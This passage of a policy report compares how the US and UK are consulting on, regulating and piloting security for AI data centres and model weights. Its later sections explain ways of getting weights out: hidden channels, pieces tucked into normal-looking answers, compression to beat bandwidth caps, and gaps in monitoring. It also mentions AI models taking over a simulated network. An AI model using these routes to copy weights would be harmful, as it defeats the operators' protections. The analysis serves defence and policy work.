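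Checkpoints, the copies of a model saved during training, show how much these starting points matter. Guo and Tomlinson discuss them as a way to recover from hardware failures. The think tank points out that each one is also a portable copy of the model, so a thief who gets into checkpoint storage may not need to access the running cluster. It recommends treating that storage as a highly privileged system. An operator who followed only NIST's draft might save checkpoints more often, and in more places, without protecting them any better.

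They also differ on monitoring. Guo and Tomlinson recommend watching how processes inside the cluster communicate with each other, although they admit that scale and speed make this difficult. The think tank warns that established monitoring techniques may be infeasible at such high data rates. Operators could settle much of this disagreement with measurements from real clusters, which agencies can request during a comment period.

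*Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from another think tank, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), suggests that NIST's Computer Security Division could write a standard with CAISI. Guo works in that division and Tomlinson at CAISI, so both offices are involved, but neither NIST's draft nor the gap analysis is a standard yet.

### CAISI's request on AI agents

CAISI had asked open questions earlier in the year. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) concerns software that uses an AI model to plan and take actions, rather than the data centres where the models run. It is useful here because it shows how an American open call works and because its results are public.

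CAISI published the request on 8 January and accepted answers until 9 March, giving respondents twice as long as the UK allowed for its call on infrastructure. The request contained 24 questions in five groups: the threats to agents, ways to protect them, ways to assess their security, limits on the environments they work in, and what government and researchers should do next. CAISI marked nine questions as priorities for respondents with little time and asked everyone to state which questions they were answering. Many did, including OpenAI, whose submission covered all nine priority questions.

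Counts of the comments received vary widely. Cybersecurity Dive reported more than 930 from organisations and individuals, based on the docket (the government's public file for the request). NIST's March slides give about 400. *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a review by Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) for the Technology Policy Institute, counted over 80 substantive comments. CAISI had promised to post only relevant comments, so duplicates and irrelevant submissions may explain part of the difference. The largest count is a poor measure of how much useful evidence arrived.

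NIST published its official summary, AI 800-5, in May, about ten weeks after the deadline. In *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations*, Riggs, Hamin and colleagues (2026) report wide agreement that agents bring new security threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. Commenters also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They wanted the government to offer practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

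The first finding is weaker evidence than it seems, because CAISI's opening question asked which threats were unique to agents compared with traditional software, so people who saw no new threats had little to write about. The agreement on adapting existing principles is more informative, because CAISI asked both which frameworks were relevant and where they might not fit.

The submissions are public, so outsiders can check such a summary against them. Wallsten and Oh Lam found that the most common position was to extend NIST's existing frameworks rather than create a new one, and they list Amazon and Microsoft among those who held it. They also noticed that several companies wanted NIST to base agents' digital identities on approaches those companies were already promoting. If NIST picked one, the company promoting it could gain a lasting advantage over everyone else. Readers of an unattributed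 summary might learn only that many respondents thought agent identity was important.

Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI all replied publicly to the US request for comment on agent security, whereas no leading developer has published a reply to the UK's call. The American method may have helped, but so did the subject. These companies sell agents and want customers to trust them, so a public letter on agent security is partly marketing. They have no such reason to write publicly about weaknesses in their own data centres.

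### How a draft and a public record change the evidence

Unlike open questions, a draft gives all commenters the same statements to accept or dispute. NIST numbers the lines of its drafts, so a commenter can object to an exact sentence and officials can collect every comment on it. This makes mistakes easier to find. For instance, Guo and Tomlinson write that the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and its first use by attackers has fallen "by more than 1,000" since 2018, without giving a unit. Any careful reader of the draft can point out the missing unit, which a broader question would not have revealed.

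A draft also gives operators a stronger reason to reply. A cloud provider with nothing to gain from answering a general question may respond quickly to a draft that assigns it a duty it thinks belongs to its customers. The law firm Wiley Rein told clients in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that Guo and Tomlinson describe security as a shared responsibility but emphasise operators' obligations more than those of tenants or model owners. It urged companies to comment before such expectations reached their contracts. The firm earns money from this kind of work, but its reading of the draft is fair.

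Officials can learn about a provider's current practice from its objection. If the provider says that it cannot record all traffic between accelerators without slowing the cluster, it probably does not do so now. Officials also know to test that claim, because the provider has an obvious reason to overstate the slowdown.

The drawback is that the draft steers the discussion. Commenters tend to correct the text they are given, and SP 800-239 contains almost nothing for an expert on cooling systems to correct. It is also hard to argue in a comment on line 560 that the whole comparison with supercomputers is a mistake. Open questions are a better way to find out that officials have misunderstood the problem, which is a reason to ask such questions before writing a draft. NIST relied on its workshop and planned listening sessions for this kind of feedback, but the workshop came too late to shape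 the first draft.

NIST also asks commenters to disclose any patents a company would need to use to follow the guidance. Patent holders may have to promise to license them for free or on reasonable terms. This reduces the risk that NIST will recommend a measure that one supplier turns out to control. It is hard to request these disclosures in an open call with no draft, because nobody yet knows what the guidance will require.

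Publishing submissions can make them more honest or less. An author has to be more careful about checkable claims when rivals and journalists can read them, but trade associations also write for that audience. The industry groups quoted by Cybersecurity Dive mostly asked for flexible or voluntary guidance on agents and warned against rushing into firm rules. Such letters are good evidence of what an industry will resist, but not of what its members can do.

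Public submissions are least useful for learning about real defences. CAISI said it would post comments on AI agents without redaction and told people to leave out anything confidential. For the data centre draft, NIST asked for comments by email and warned that all of them could become public under the Freedom of Information Act, but it did not promise to post them. Commenters therefore have little assurance of secrecy, and outsiders may not be able to read the comments. Listening sessions could collect more sensitive facts, but the public would have to rely on NIST's account of them.

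### How voluntary guidance becomes binding

SP 800-239 is voluntary for private companies, but parts of an eventual overlay could become compulsory for many that run AI compute, mostly through government purchasing.

NIST wrote SP 800-53, for example, as a catalogue of controls for federal information systems, and agencies then passed the requirements on to suppliers. According to Wiley Rein's alert, contractors must implement the catalogue under federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP, the government's scheme for approving cloud services. NIST's guidance on supply chain risk, SP 800-161, applies in a similar way to particular purchases. Congress can also write security requirements into defence procurement law.

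The requirement is voluntary in a narrow sense, because a company can refuse a federal contract. But a large cloud provider that refused would lose a major customer. Once a provider has built a security control for government work, using it for all customers may be cheaper, and commercial customers may start asking for it too.

Courts and insurers can extend the effect to companies that never sell to the government. Wallsten and Oh Lam expect courts to use NIST's guidance on agents as a benchmark for reasonable care in negligence cases, and insurers to use it when deciding whom to cover. Mondaq's *NIST Releases Draft Framework For AI Cybersecurity, Solicits Public Comment* makes much the same prediction about a separate NIST draft on AI and cybersecurity. A company that ignored such guidance and then lost customers' data would have to justify ignoring it. These predictions are less certain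 than the purchasing rules, which already exist.

A contract could not rely on SP 800-239 as it stands, because contracts need requirements that someone can check, and the draft mainly describes threats and gives general advice. The overlay would have to specify which controls an operator needs and how an assessor should test them. Companies therefore have a strong incentive to comment on the later documents, where a change of wording could save them a great deal of money.

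Purchasing rules also normally apply only to the systems that a supplier uses to serve the government, and the greatest risk may lie elsewhere. A developer could sell an agency access to a finished model through an approved cloud service while training the next one on a cluster that no agency uses. That cluster would hold new and very valuable weights, but the contract might not cover it unless the government made the cluster's security a condition of buying the model.

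## What two earlier UK consultations led to

The UK's 2026 call is too recent to judge by its results, but two earlier consultations are old enough for outsiders to compare their first questions with what followed. One, on data centres, began in 2022 and led to a Bill that Parliament had almost finished considering by early December 2026. The other, on the cyber security of AI, began in 2024 and led to a voluntary code of practice and then an international standard.

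### The 2022 questions about data centres

In May 2022 the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, which then handled digital policy, opened a call for views on how well the UK's data centres were protected. *Data storage and processing infrastructure security and resilience* (2022) stayed open until 7 August. Officials worried that hostile states might gain access to the data stored in these centres, and that a failure might interrupt services the economy depends on.

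Cloud providers already had security duties under the Network and Information Systems (NIS) Regulations 2018, which also cover essential services such as energy and water. Those duties did not apply to companies that only rented out space for other people's servers (colocation). In 2020, ministers had promised a stronger framework for managing such risks, so the main open question was what form it should take.

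The questions were more structured than those of 2026. Officials listed seven kinds of risk and asked operators to rate how fully their sites mitigated each one, from "completely" to "not at all". Operators had to explain their ratings and say how confident they were in their defences. Officials also asked who the operators' customers were. Replies could be up to 10 pages long.

The call described six measures that the government might adopt. Four would legally require operators to keep services running, manage security risks, report incidents and make a senior person accountable for security. The other two would let the authorities demand information and test a site's security by trying to break into its systems. Operators could read about these measures before they described their own defences, which gave them a reason to describe those defences favourably.

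### What the replies and the audits showed

The government published its summary of the replies 16 months after the deadline, as an annex to DSIT's *Protecting and enhancing the security and resilience of UK data infrastructure* (2023). Data centre operators and cloud providers mostly said they had the risks under control, and they preferred voluntary measures or none. Other respondents, such as research institutions and consultancies, were less confident and wanted a regulator, penalties and more transparency.

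The two groups' views matched their financial interests, since operators would have to pay to comply with new rules and some consultancies could earn money by helping them. The annex did not include the number of people who held each view, and DSIT noted that it had not assessed whether the claims in it were reliable. Officials could not have decided from the replies alone which group was right.

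The more useful replies described specific weaknesses. Some operators reported that most data centres could not cope with temperatures above 38°C, and they had little reason to make this up. Respondents warned that the computers controlling power and cooling were less secure than ordinary IT. Others said that smaller sites and sites that companies run for themselves might have weaker physical security because their owners had less to spend. Respondents also noted that nobody had a reliable list of the UK's data centres. DSIT could only estimate that about 170 colocation operators ran at least 250 sites.

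Officials also had evidence from audits, in addition to the written answers. The NCSC and the National Protective Security Authority, which advises on physical security and staff vetting, examined a sample of data centres whose operators had agreed to an audit. They found generally high standards, but also inconsistencies and gaps. The sample may well have understated these weaknesses, because operators who volunteer for an audit are probably more confident in their security than those who don't.

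DSIT had much weaker evidence about the cost of failures. Its analysts combined an estimate of what an outage costs per megawatt of capacity with records of cloud outages. They assumed that data centres caused half of those outages. They also assumed that cost rises in proportion to duration, though they knew it does not. They estimated about 20 incidents a year, costing the data centre industry a total in the "low single-digit billions". That looks high, since DSIT put the industry's revenue at £4.6 billion in 2021, and even £1 billion would be more than a fifth of it.

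The model also left out data theft and ransomware because DSIT had too little data on them. The government therefore had a rough estimate of the cost of accidents, but not of the attacks that had partly prompted the exercise.

DSIT acknowledged that it lacked reliable data, and blamed this largely on the absence of reporting duties and of a regulator with the power to collect information. It also invoked the precautionary principle, arguing that when the possible harm is severe and its likelihood unknown, the government should treat the risk as likely enough to act on. DSIT therefore used the lack of evidence as part of its case for regulation. This is a good argument for making companies supply information, but a weaker one for security requirements, which cost money whether or not the risk turns out to be large.

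### From the 2023 proposal to the Bill

The consultation ran from 14 December 2023 to 22 February 2024. DSIT proposed that data centre companies should register with a regulator, take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures and report significant incidents. It did not say who the regulator would be.

The new government elected in July 2024 kept the policy. In September it designated data centres as critical national infrastructure, a status they share with energy and water. The 2023 consultation had already raised the idea. A minister later explained, in a debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Draft Infrastructure Planning (Business or Commercial Projects) (Amendment) Regulations 2025* (2025), that the loss or compromise of data centres could severely disrupt essential services or damage national security. Designation came quickly partly because it needed no Act of Parliament,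 but it did not give operators new cyber security duties.

Those duties are in the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which ministers introduced on 12 November 2025, three and a half years after the call for views opened. The Bill amends the NIS Regulations to make data centres an essential service. The main differences from the 2023 proposal are these:

| | Proposal, December 2023 | Bill |
|---|---|---|
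| Data centres covered | Mainly those that rent space or servers to other companies | Those, and also data centres that companies run solely for themselves |
| Minimum size | None | 1 megawatt (MW) of IT load, or 10 MW for a company's own data centre |
| Regulator | Not chosen | Ofcom, the communications regulator, jointly with the secretary of state |
| Incident reports | Significant incidents to the regulator, and in some cases to customers | First notice within 24 hours, fuller report within 72 hours, then notice to affected customers |
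| Legal basis | Left open | The existing NIS Regulations |

IT load is the electrical power that the computing equipment can draw, excluding cooling and lighting. Any large AI cluster in the UK would exceed both thresholds. The government's AI Growth Zones, areas where it offers data centres faster grid connections and cheaper energy, are meant to support sites of more than 500 MW (Clark, Woodhouse and colleagues, 2026, *Data centres*). According to Mondaq's *The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill*, foreign operators are also covered if they deliver the service in the UK, and Ofcom will do the day-to-day regulation.

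Operators above the threshold must take steps to secure the networks and systems they rely on. They must report a significant compromise even if the service never stopped, according to Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026), and the NCSC receives the reports along with the regulator. In the version of the bill ministers introduced, the most serious breaches carried a maximum fine of £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and lesser ones carried a maximum of £10 million or 2%. Mondaq's *United Kingdom Proposes Changes In The Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* notes that UK fines could be higher than those under NIS2, the EU's equivalent law.

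As of 5 December 2026, the Bill was not yet law. It went to the House of Lords on 17 June, according to MLex's *UK cyber bill document sets out proposed changes to NIS framework* (2026). The Lords amended it, partly to let the government gather information about incidents involving AI agents. MPs considered the amendments on 24 November, and the Lords were due to consider the Commons' changes on 7 December. Both Houses must agree on the same text before the Bill can become law.

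### How far the evidence explains the Bill

The 2022 replies and the audits help explain why the government acted. Data centres were important, their standards varied and no regulator was responsible for them. The warning that companies' own data centres might be less secure may also explain why the Bill covers more than DSIT's proposal, which had focused on sites that serve other companies.

The minimum size is harder to explain from the same evidence, because respondents had warned that small sites might be weaker, yet the Bill exempts the smallest. DSIT may have decided that an outage at a small site would do too little harm to justify the cost of regulation, and respondents to the 2023 consultation may have argued this. But power consumption is an imperfect measure of importance, because a small data centre could hold a hospital's records or a valuable model.

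Baroness Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed an amendment in August 2026 to address this. The amendment, printed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026), would bring a data centre of any size into scope if Ofcom thought an incident there was likely to have a significant impact on the economy or society. This test would be more precise, but Ofcom would need to know what each small site holds, which is the kind of information the government lacked.

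Mondaq's *The UK Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* attributes the inclusion of data centres to a wish to match NIS2, which the EU adopted in December 2022. The bill and NIS2 have the same deadlines of 24 and 72 hours. However, the UK had promised action in 2020 and begun consulting before the EU adopted NIS2, so matching it cannot be the only reason. Most likely, ministers concluded from the domestic evidence that data centres needed rules, and based much of the content of those rules on the existing NIS system and the EU's example.

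The consultations left one practical problem unresolved. Microsoft has objected that a company running data centres solely to provide its own cloud service could face two sets of duties for the same operation, one as a cloud provider and one as a data centre operator. Much AI compute is organised this way. DSIT had anticipated the overlap in 2023, when it said it might add exemptions to avoid it.

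### The 2024 call for views on AI security

DSIT opened its call for views on the cyber security of AI on 15 May 2024 and closed it on 9 August. The call worked as a consultation on a voluntary code of practice with 12 principles, which DSIT had already drafted. DSIT planned to publish the code and then use it as the basis for a global standard. The code is about protecting AI models and systems from attackers. It overlaps with compute security but covers buildings and hardware in much less detail.

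DSIT's *Government response on AI cyber security* (2025) reports 123 replies, 68% of them from organisations. Respondents could answer 28 closed questions and expand on their answers in 22 open ones. The closed questions made these replies easier to tally than the data centre ones, although a trade association with many members counted the same as one individual.

Of the 116 respondents who answered the main question, 80% supported the plan, 11% opposed it and 9% did not know. Support for the 12 principles ranged from 83% to 90%. Several respondents asked DSIT to make the requirements compulsory, but it declined, citing this level of support.

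The figures show that DSIT's plan was widely acceptable, but not that most respondents opposed compulsory rules. DSIT asked whether people agreed with a voluntary code followed by a standard, not whether they preferred a voluntary code to a compulsory one. Someone who wanted binding rules could have said yes because they thought a voluntary code was better than nothing or a useful first step. The 11% who said no, about 13 respondents, included some who saw no need for a new standard and others who wanted compulsory requirements immediately.

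DSIT also misread the answers about whether the code was detailed enough. It wrote that a majority thought so, but only 45% said yes, while 32% said no and 23% did not know. Even among those who said yes and explained their answer, the most common comment was a request for more detail.

The written comments also came from small numbers of people. DSIT called a theme "frequently cited" if at least 15% of those answering an open question raised it. Some of these questions had only 27 answers, so five people were enough. DSIT published the numbers and admitted that some themes came from only a few replies, so readers can check its reasoning, which they cannot do for the 2022 summary.

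### What changed in the code, and the ETSI standard

DSIT published the code on 31 January 2025, eight and a half months after the call opened. It had made several changes, most of which it could trace to particular comments:

- It commissioned a guide to implementing the code, with small and medium-sized companies particularly in mind, but did not add more detailed rules to the code itself.
- It replaced the term "data controller" with "data custodian", because the original already has a specific meaning in data protection law.
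- It widened the definition of a developer to include people who adapt an existing model.
- It added a 13th principle, on transferring or retiring models and their training data.

The last of these is the most relevant to compute security, because it could reduce the number of forgotten copies of a model.

Respondents found faults in a specific text, and DSIT made these changes to correct many of them. NIST hopes to use comments on its data centre draft in the same way. The replies had much less effect on the larger choice between voluntary and compulsory requirements, which DSIT had made before consulting.

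DSIT took the code to the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI), a standards body whose members include many technology companies. It chose ETSI because industry has a large role there, its standards are free and its process is usually fast. In April 2025, 11 months after the UK's call opened, ETSI published TS 104 223, a technical specification of baseline security requirements for AI models and systems. Compliance is voluntary, but a company that claims to comply must meet every requirement worded with "shall".

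In June 2026 ETSI published a separate specification for AI computing platforms, TS 104 033, which is closer to compute security than the UK code is. But DSIT had set out to create a standard for AI models and systems. There is no clear evidence that the platform specification grew out of the UK's work, so it should not count as a result of the 2024 call.

In his foreword to the January 2025 response, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, also promised legal requirements for the "handful of companies" developing the most powerful AI. Nearly two years later, the government had not committed to a dedicated AI Bill, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. The code therefore remains voluntary even for those companies.

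### Why one led to legal duties and the other did not

After both consultations, the government chose the type of measure that officials had put forward in their first detailed proposal, and the replies affected the details more than the choice of measure. The government is legislating on data centres, although operators generally preferred to avoid legislation. Several respondents to the AI call wanted compulsory requirements, but the government did not introduce them.

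Data centres were also easier to regulate. Officials could define a data centre, measure its size and estimate how many there were, and the 10 largest operators earned 80% of the industry's revenue. Ministers could amend an existing law, the NIS Regulations, and Australia and Germany had already put legal duties on data centres. The AI code, by contrast, applies to almost anyone who develops or runs an AI system, including small companies and people who adapt open-source models. It would be hard to write one set of binding rules for all of them, but that doesn't justify exempting the few largest developers, as Kyle recognised in his promise.

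The kind of harm probably mattered too. When a data centre fails, hospitals and banks that had no say in its security may stop working, and its operator bears only part of the harm. DSIT used this argument to justify regulation in 2023. A weakness in a small company's chatbot may harm mainly that company and its customers, which makes a voluntary code easier to defend. The case for a voluntary code is much weaker for a leading model, because criminals who steal one could use it against people who have never dealt with the developer.

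The voluntary route was much faster. The AI code was ready in less than nine months, while the data centre work was still unfinished in December 2026 after about four years and seven months, which is long enough to design and build a large data centre. Parliament accounts for only about 13 months of that. Most of the time passed before the Bill existed, while officials gathered evidence, consulted again and waited for a place in the legislative programme.

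Two cases cannot show which of these factors was decisive, because they differ in all of them. Both also ended in a published result, and a consultation that officials quietly abandoned might suggest different lessons. Officials had intelligence and private conversations, so some changes that look unexplained to outsiders may have had good reasons. It is also too early to know whether either measure has improved security, since the Bill's duties are not yet in force. Still, the pattern is a reason for caution about the 2026 call, which gives outsiders little idea of what might follow because it did not propose a measure.

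### Model weights

Neither result deals much with the theft of model weights. The Bill's duties apply to data centres as an essential service, which the public mainly needs to keep running, and copying a model doesn't interrupt that service. The duty to report compromises that cause no disruption could cover a serious enough theft, but only after someone had noticed it.

The duties may also fall on a company that isn't responsible for the servers holding the model weights. DSIT said in 2023 that a data centre company's duties should match the service it provides, and may extend only as far as the door of the room or the rack. A colocation company would then have to keep intruders out of the building, but the AI developer renting the space would still be responsible for its own servers. A developer that runs its own site of 10 MW or more would be the regulated operator, but many developers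 rent their compute.

The AI code tells developers to put "proportionate protections" in place where model weights could be confidential. It does not specify which attackers those protections should stop, and no regulator checks them. A developer could reasonably claim to follow that instruction with defences at either SL2 or SL4 on RAND's scale.

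## Technical pilots: what they test and what they can show

A government can learn from written replies that a security method exists, but it needs a technical pilot to learn how well the method works and what it costs. The public replies to the UK's 2026 call contained no cost figures and did not establish whether confidential computing is compatible with close monitoring. Officials could investigate both points by building and measuring a small system that combines confidential computing with close monitoring.

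The UK government describes its planned pilots as "structured evaluation of approaches in a controlled environment". It does not appear to have published a test plan, but these terms have fairly clear meanings in security testing. A structured evaluation puts every method through the same tests so that officials can compare the results. A controlled environment is equipment reserved for the trial, which testers can attack without endangering anyone's data and adjust one setting at a time.

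Even simple measurements need experimental controls. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much confidential computing slows AI chips. One early run suggested a 16% performance loss on a workload, but the true loss was about 2%. A previous test had left the chip in a bad state. An official who saw only the first figure might have rejected a usable technology. The researchers then restarted the machine before each test and compared protected and unprotected runs on the same hardware.

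### Secure boot and attestation

When a server starts, it loads its firmware, then a small program that finds the operating system, then the operating system itself. With secure boot, each piece checks the digital signature on the next before running it, and the server stops loading if a signature is missing or wrong. The chain of checks starts from a key or code that the manufacturer fixed in the hardware. If an intruder replaces the firmware with an unsigned version, the server will not run it.

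Attestation lets a model's owner decide remotely whether to trust a machine. As each component loads, the machine computes its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the component. A chip signs the list of hashes with a key that only it holds, and the owner compares the list with an approved one. The UK wants this evidence to cover the whole stack, from hardware and firmware up to the model weights and any AI agents.

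Both methods detect changes to software, but neither can find a flaw in approved software. An attacker who exploits such a flaw after the server has started may leave every hash correct. Someone who steals a signing key can approve malicious firmware, and an old version with a known weakness will pass unless the operator has blocked it. Attestation also doesn't show who is near the machine. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne) suggests linking attestation to tamper-evident cameras and access logs, and letting third parties check the combined record.

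A pilot can test most of this directly. Testers would alter a byte of firmware, load an outdated version or swap the weights, and see whether the check fails as it should. They would also need to count false refusals after routine updates. In a cluster of 100,000 accelerators with eight per server, a false refusal rate of 1% would put 125 servers out of use after every update. Staff under pressure to restore them might be tempted to switch the check off.

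### Confidential computing on accelerators

Confidential computing began on ordinary processors, but a large model's weights sit mostly in the accelerators' memory, so the accelerators need protection too. In the system that Asad and Grunseid tested, Intel's processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with keys that the cloud provider's software never holds. Nvidia's accelerators encrypt their links to the processor and to each other, and release the keys for a session only after attestation succeeds. This should prevent a dishonest administrator or another customer on the same server from reading the weights.

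*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati et al., 2026) identifies several gaps. It is a draft from the SL5 Task Force, whose contributors include security staff from OpenAI and Anthropic. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the processor's protected region to isolate their memory, so an attacker who breaks the processor's protection may reach the accelerator too. Suppliers' security promises also exclude physical attacks. The draft adds that an attacker could combine several permitted operations to leak data that no single operation would reveal.

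IAPS thinks today's AI hardware is probably also poorly defended against attackers who measure its power use or electromagnetic emissions to work out secrets such as encryption keys. Independent researchers struggle to check this because the designs are not public. It is a good subject for a government pilot because officials may be able to persuade a chip vendor to share documents it would not give to a university.

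Pilots also need to specify whose secrets they protect. A paper by Pattern Labs and Anthropic on confidential inference (running a model inside protected hardware) treats protecting users' data separately from protecting the model. A service could pass a test of user data protection and still leave the model's weights exposed to its own staff.

Confidential computing also makes monitoring harder. Nvidia's confidential mode disables detailed profiling of the accelerator and some precise timing, because an attacker could use them to infer protected data. Security staff can still monitor the server's processor and the total output, but they can see much less of what the accelerator is doing. A pilot could measure how much of that lost information monitoring tools can recover by running inside the protected region.

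### What confidential computing costs

Two studies from the summer of 2026 give quite different figures. In *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) sent requests at a fixed rate to two fairly small models on a Google Cloud server with one Nvidia H100. Asad and Grunseid used up to eight B200s, which belong to Nvidia's next chip generation, Blackwell, and models of up to 397 billion parameters.

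| Task | Accelerators | Cost of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Answering requests, Mistral-7B | One H100 | 15% less output |
| Answering requests, Qwen3-30B-A3B | One H100 | 17% less output |
| Answering requests, Qwen3-8B, standard software | One B200 | 34–39% less output |
| Answering requests, Qwen2.5-72B, modified software | One B200 | Typically about 1% less output, 6.5% at worst |
| Answering requests, MiniMax-M2.7, tuned, long answers | Four B200s | 1.5% less output |
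| The same | Eight B200s | About 3% less output |
| The same, but with short answers | Eight B200s | 14% less output |
| Training a 41-billion-parameter model, 16-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | 13% longer per step |
| The same, 8-bit arithmetic | Eight B200s | 24% longer per step |

Wang and colleagues report gaps of 17.7% and 21.1% for their two models because they divide the lost output by the lower, protected figure. The table uses the unprotected figure as the divisor, as Asad and Grunseid do. If a pilot did not fix the formula in advance, one supplier could look several percentage points worse than another only because their gaps were calculated differently.

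Users of the H100 also waited 22% to 28% longer for the first word of an answer. The larger model reached its maximum output at 32 simultaneous requests with protection on, compared with about 40 without it. Wang and colleagues suggest reserving 15–25% more capacity as a first estimate. They ran their tests with secure boot switched off, so their figures are for a system that lacked one of the basic protections.

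Asad and Grunseid traced the slowdown to two causes. First, the processor has to encrypt every command it sends to an accelerator, which adds about 12 microseconds each time. This delay is trivial for a single command, but vLLM, a widely used program for running models, sent about 185 commands for each step of an answer, and its output fell by a third. Second, standard software makes the accelerator wait while the processor copies back each new token. Programmers can remove nearly all of the slowdown by bundling the commands and copying in the background.

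The second cause is the encryption of traffic between accelerators, which reduces bandwidth by roughly 10–18%. Software cannot remove this loss. It matters most in training, because accelerators constantly exchange results, and it is the reason training slows down more than answering requests does. An earlier study, *Characterization of GPU TEE Overheads in Distributed Data Parallel ML Training* (2025), also focused on this exchange, because previous work had looked mainly at traffic between processor and accelerator.

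Two employees of Confidential.ai wrote the B200 paper, and the company presumably benefits if the technology appears to add little overhead. But the paper reports both good and bad results and explains how to reproduce them. For a model that runs inside one server, speed is no longer a strong reason to reject confidential computing. The training figure is harder to dismiss, because an extra 10% on a run costing hundreds of millions of dollars is tens of millions. Neither paper tests whether the protection works.

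### Encrypted weights and approved machines

The Confidential Computing Consortium wants model owners to combine these methods by encrypting the weights and releasing the key only to a machine that passes attestation. It compares this to digital rights management, the technology that stops people from copying films. The main benefit is that a thief who finds the file on a backup disk or a forgotten server cannot use it without the key. This also protects the checkpoints saved during training, provided the operator encrypts them too.

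The approved software still has to decrypt the weights to run the model, so an attacker who controls that software can copy them. Cancelling a key does not remove weights that a machine has already loaded, and anyone who can edit the list of approved software can add a version that leaks them. Thiergart and colleagues would require two people to authorise critical operations and let only tested, signed code run near the weights.

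Insiders are therefore the interesting part of the trial. Testers could give one team member an ordinary engineer's account and see whether that person can get a malicious program approved without help. They should also switch off the key service while servers are restarting. If no machine can load the model until the service returns, the operator has gained confidentiality but lost reliability, and may quietly keep a spare key somewhere less safe.

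### One-way links, filters and capped links

A data diode is a device that physically lets data travel in only one direction. In a simple optical version, a fibre has only a transmitter at one end and only a receiver at the other. An operator can use it to send software and questions into a secure cluster without opening a path back along the same fibre.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes sites built around diodes, strict separation between systems, and formal methods (mathematical proofs that a design behaves as intended). It argues that operators could build such sites now with proven technology. It also acknowledges that limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make them unsuitable for most uses, and recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilots.

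Even these sites need an outbound path, because a model is useless if its answers can't leave. A filter on that path can restrict messages to certain formats, inspect each one and rebuild it before passing it on. This stops someone from openly sending out a file of weights, but it is much less reliable against an attacker who hides small pieces of the weights in messages that look like normal answers.

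Capping the speed of the outbound link limits how much an attacker can steal even when the filter fails. As *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, if only 10 gigabytes leave a data centre, no attack can have stolen more than that. According to *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), Anthropic already limits outbound data in this way.

A hypothetical model with one trillion parameters, each stored in one byte, would be a file of 8 trillion bits. A thief using the whole of a 1 gigabit per second link would need 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours, to steal it. At 1 megabit per second, the same theft would take 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

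Those 93 days help only if the operator is monitoring for theft. Some advanced intrusions go unnoticed for years, so an operator needs to measure how much data leaves and investigate any unexplained total. The thief may also shrink the file before sending it out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites preliminary work suggesting that one bit per parameter is probably feasible if the thief can retrain the damaged model afterwards. In the example, that would cut the time from 93 days to less than 12.

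The cap also restricts honest users. One of Asad and Grunseid's eight-accelerator servers produced about 5,700 tokens per second in confidential mode, or 0.18 megabits per second at roughly four bytes of text per token. A 1-megabit link could therefore carry the output of only about five such servers, and in practice it might not carry even one. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, note that a common format for streaming answers adds about 200 bytes to every token, which would raise one server's traffic to about 9 megabits per second.

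A tight cap therefore suits a research cluster or a small government site much better than a public chatbot. Operators could make the cap less restrictive by removing the data wrapped around the text and compressing the text itself, which shrinks much more easily than weights do. *Haiku to Opus* goes further and suggests having the most capable model send only a few bits of guidance to a weaker model outside, which would write the full answer.

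Thiergart and colleagues would enforce the cap in hardware and move anything larger on encrypted disks. They acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several sites, which some companies already do. A pilot would also have to cap every route out. According to IAPS, weights can leave through the management network or a hidden channel as well as the main connection, so a trial that capped only the main connection could make the weights seem secure when they could still leave another way.

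### Monitoring the links inside a cluster

An intruder who has reached one server will usually try to reach others. The UK wants to detect such attempts on the fast links between accelerators, servers and storage. The Foundation for American Innovation found no equivalent of a firewall on these links.

Cankaya and colleagues instead propose putting a device on every cable between the cluster and the outside world. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes through it and rewrites the parts of each message where someone could hide information. An auditor who later becomes suspicious can demand the original data and check it against the hash. They designed the device to verify international agreements on AI, but an operator could use similar records to investigate a theft.

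The proposed device is meant to be added to existing clusters of about 100,000 accelerators. A demonstration version would cost an estimated few months' work by a small team of engineers, which is cheap for a government pilot. The device is still only a design, and it would not observe work inside the cluster. It would rely on guards and cameras to make sure nobody has installed a secret cable or transmitter. An attacker could also hide data in the text that users exchange with the model.

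Inside the cluster, operators could record how much data each accelerator sends and where, without reading the content. If they encrypt the links, as Thiergart and colleagues want, these records may be all an outside monitor can see. They might be enough to catch a server that contacts a storage system it doesn't normally use, but much less useful against an intruder who copies normal traffic patterns.

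False alarms would be expensive. The Foundation for American Innovation notes that the cost of lost computing time complicates decisions about containing an attack, because a halted cluster earns nothing. A monitor that detects every attack in a laboratory may be useless if it also raises fifty alarms a day in a working cluster. Hardware in the largest centres fails daily, so testers should mix their attacks with ordinary faults and record how many of each the monitor flags.

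### How much a failed attack proves

A pilot can measure the cost of a security method fairly easily, but the method's strength depends on who attacks it. In December 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that AI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network, which had no active defenders. A pilot would therefore prove very little if its simulated attacker were weaker than those models. Thiergart and colleagues plan for operations comparable to 1,000 people working for years with budgets of up to $1 billion, which no pilot can reproduce.

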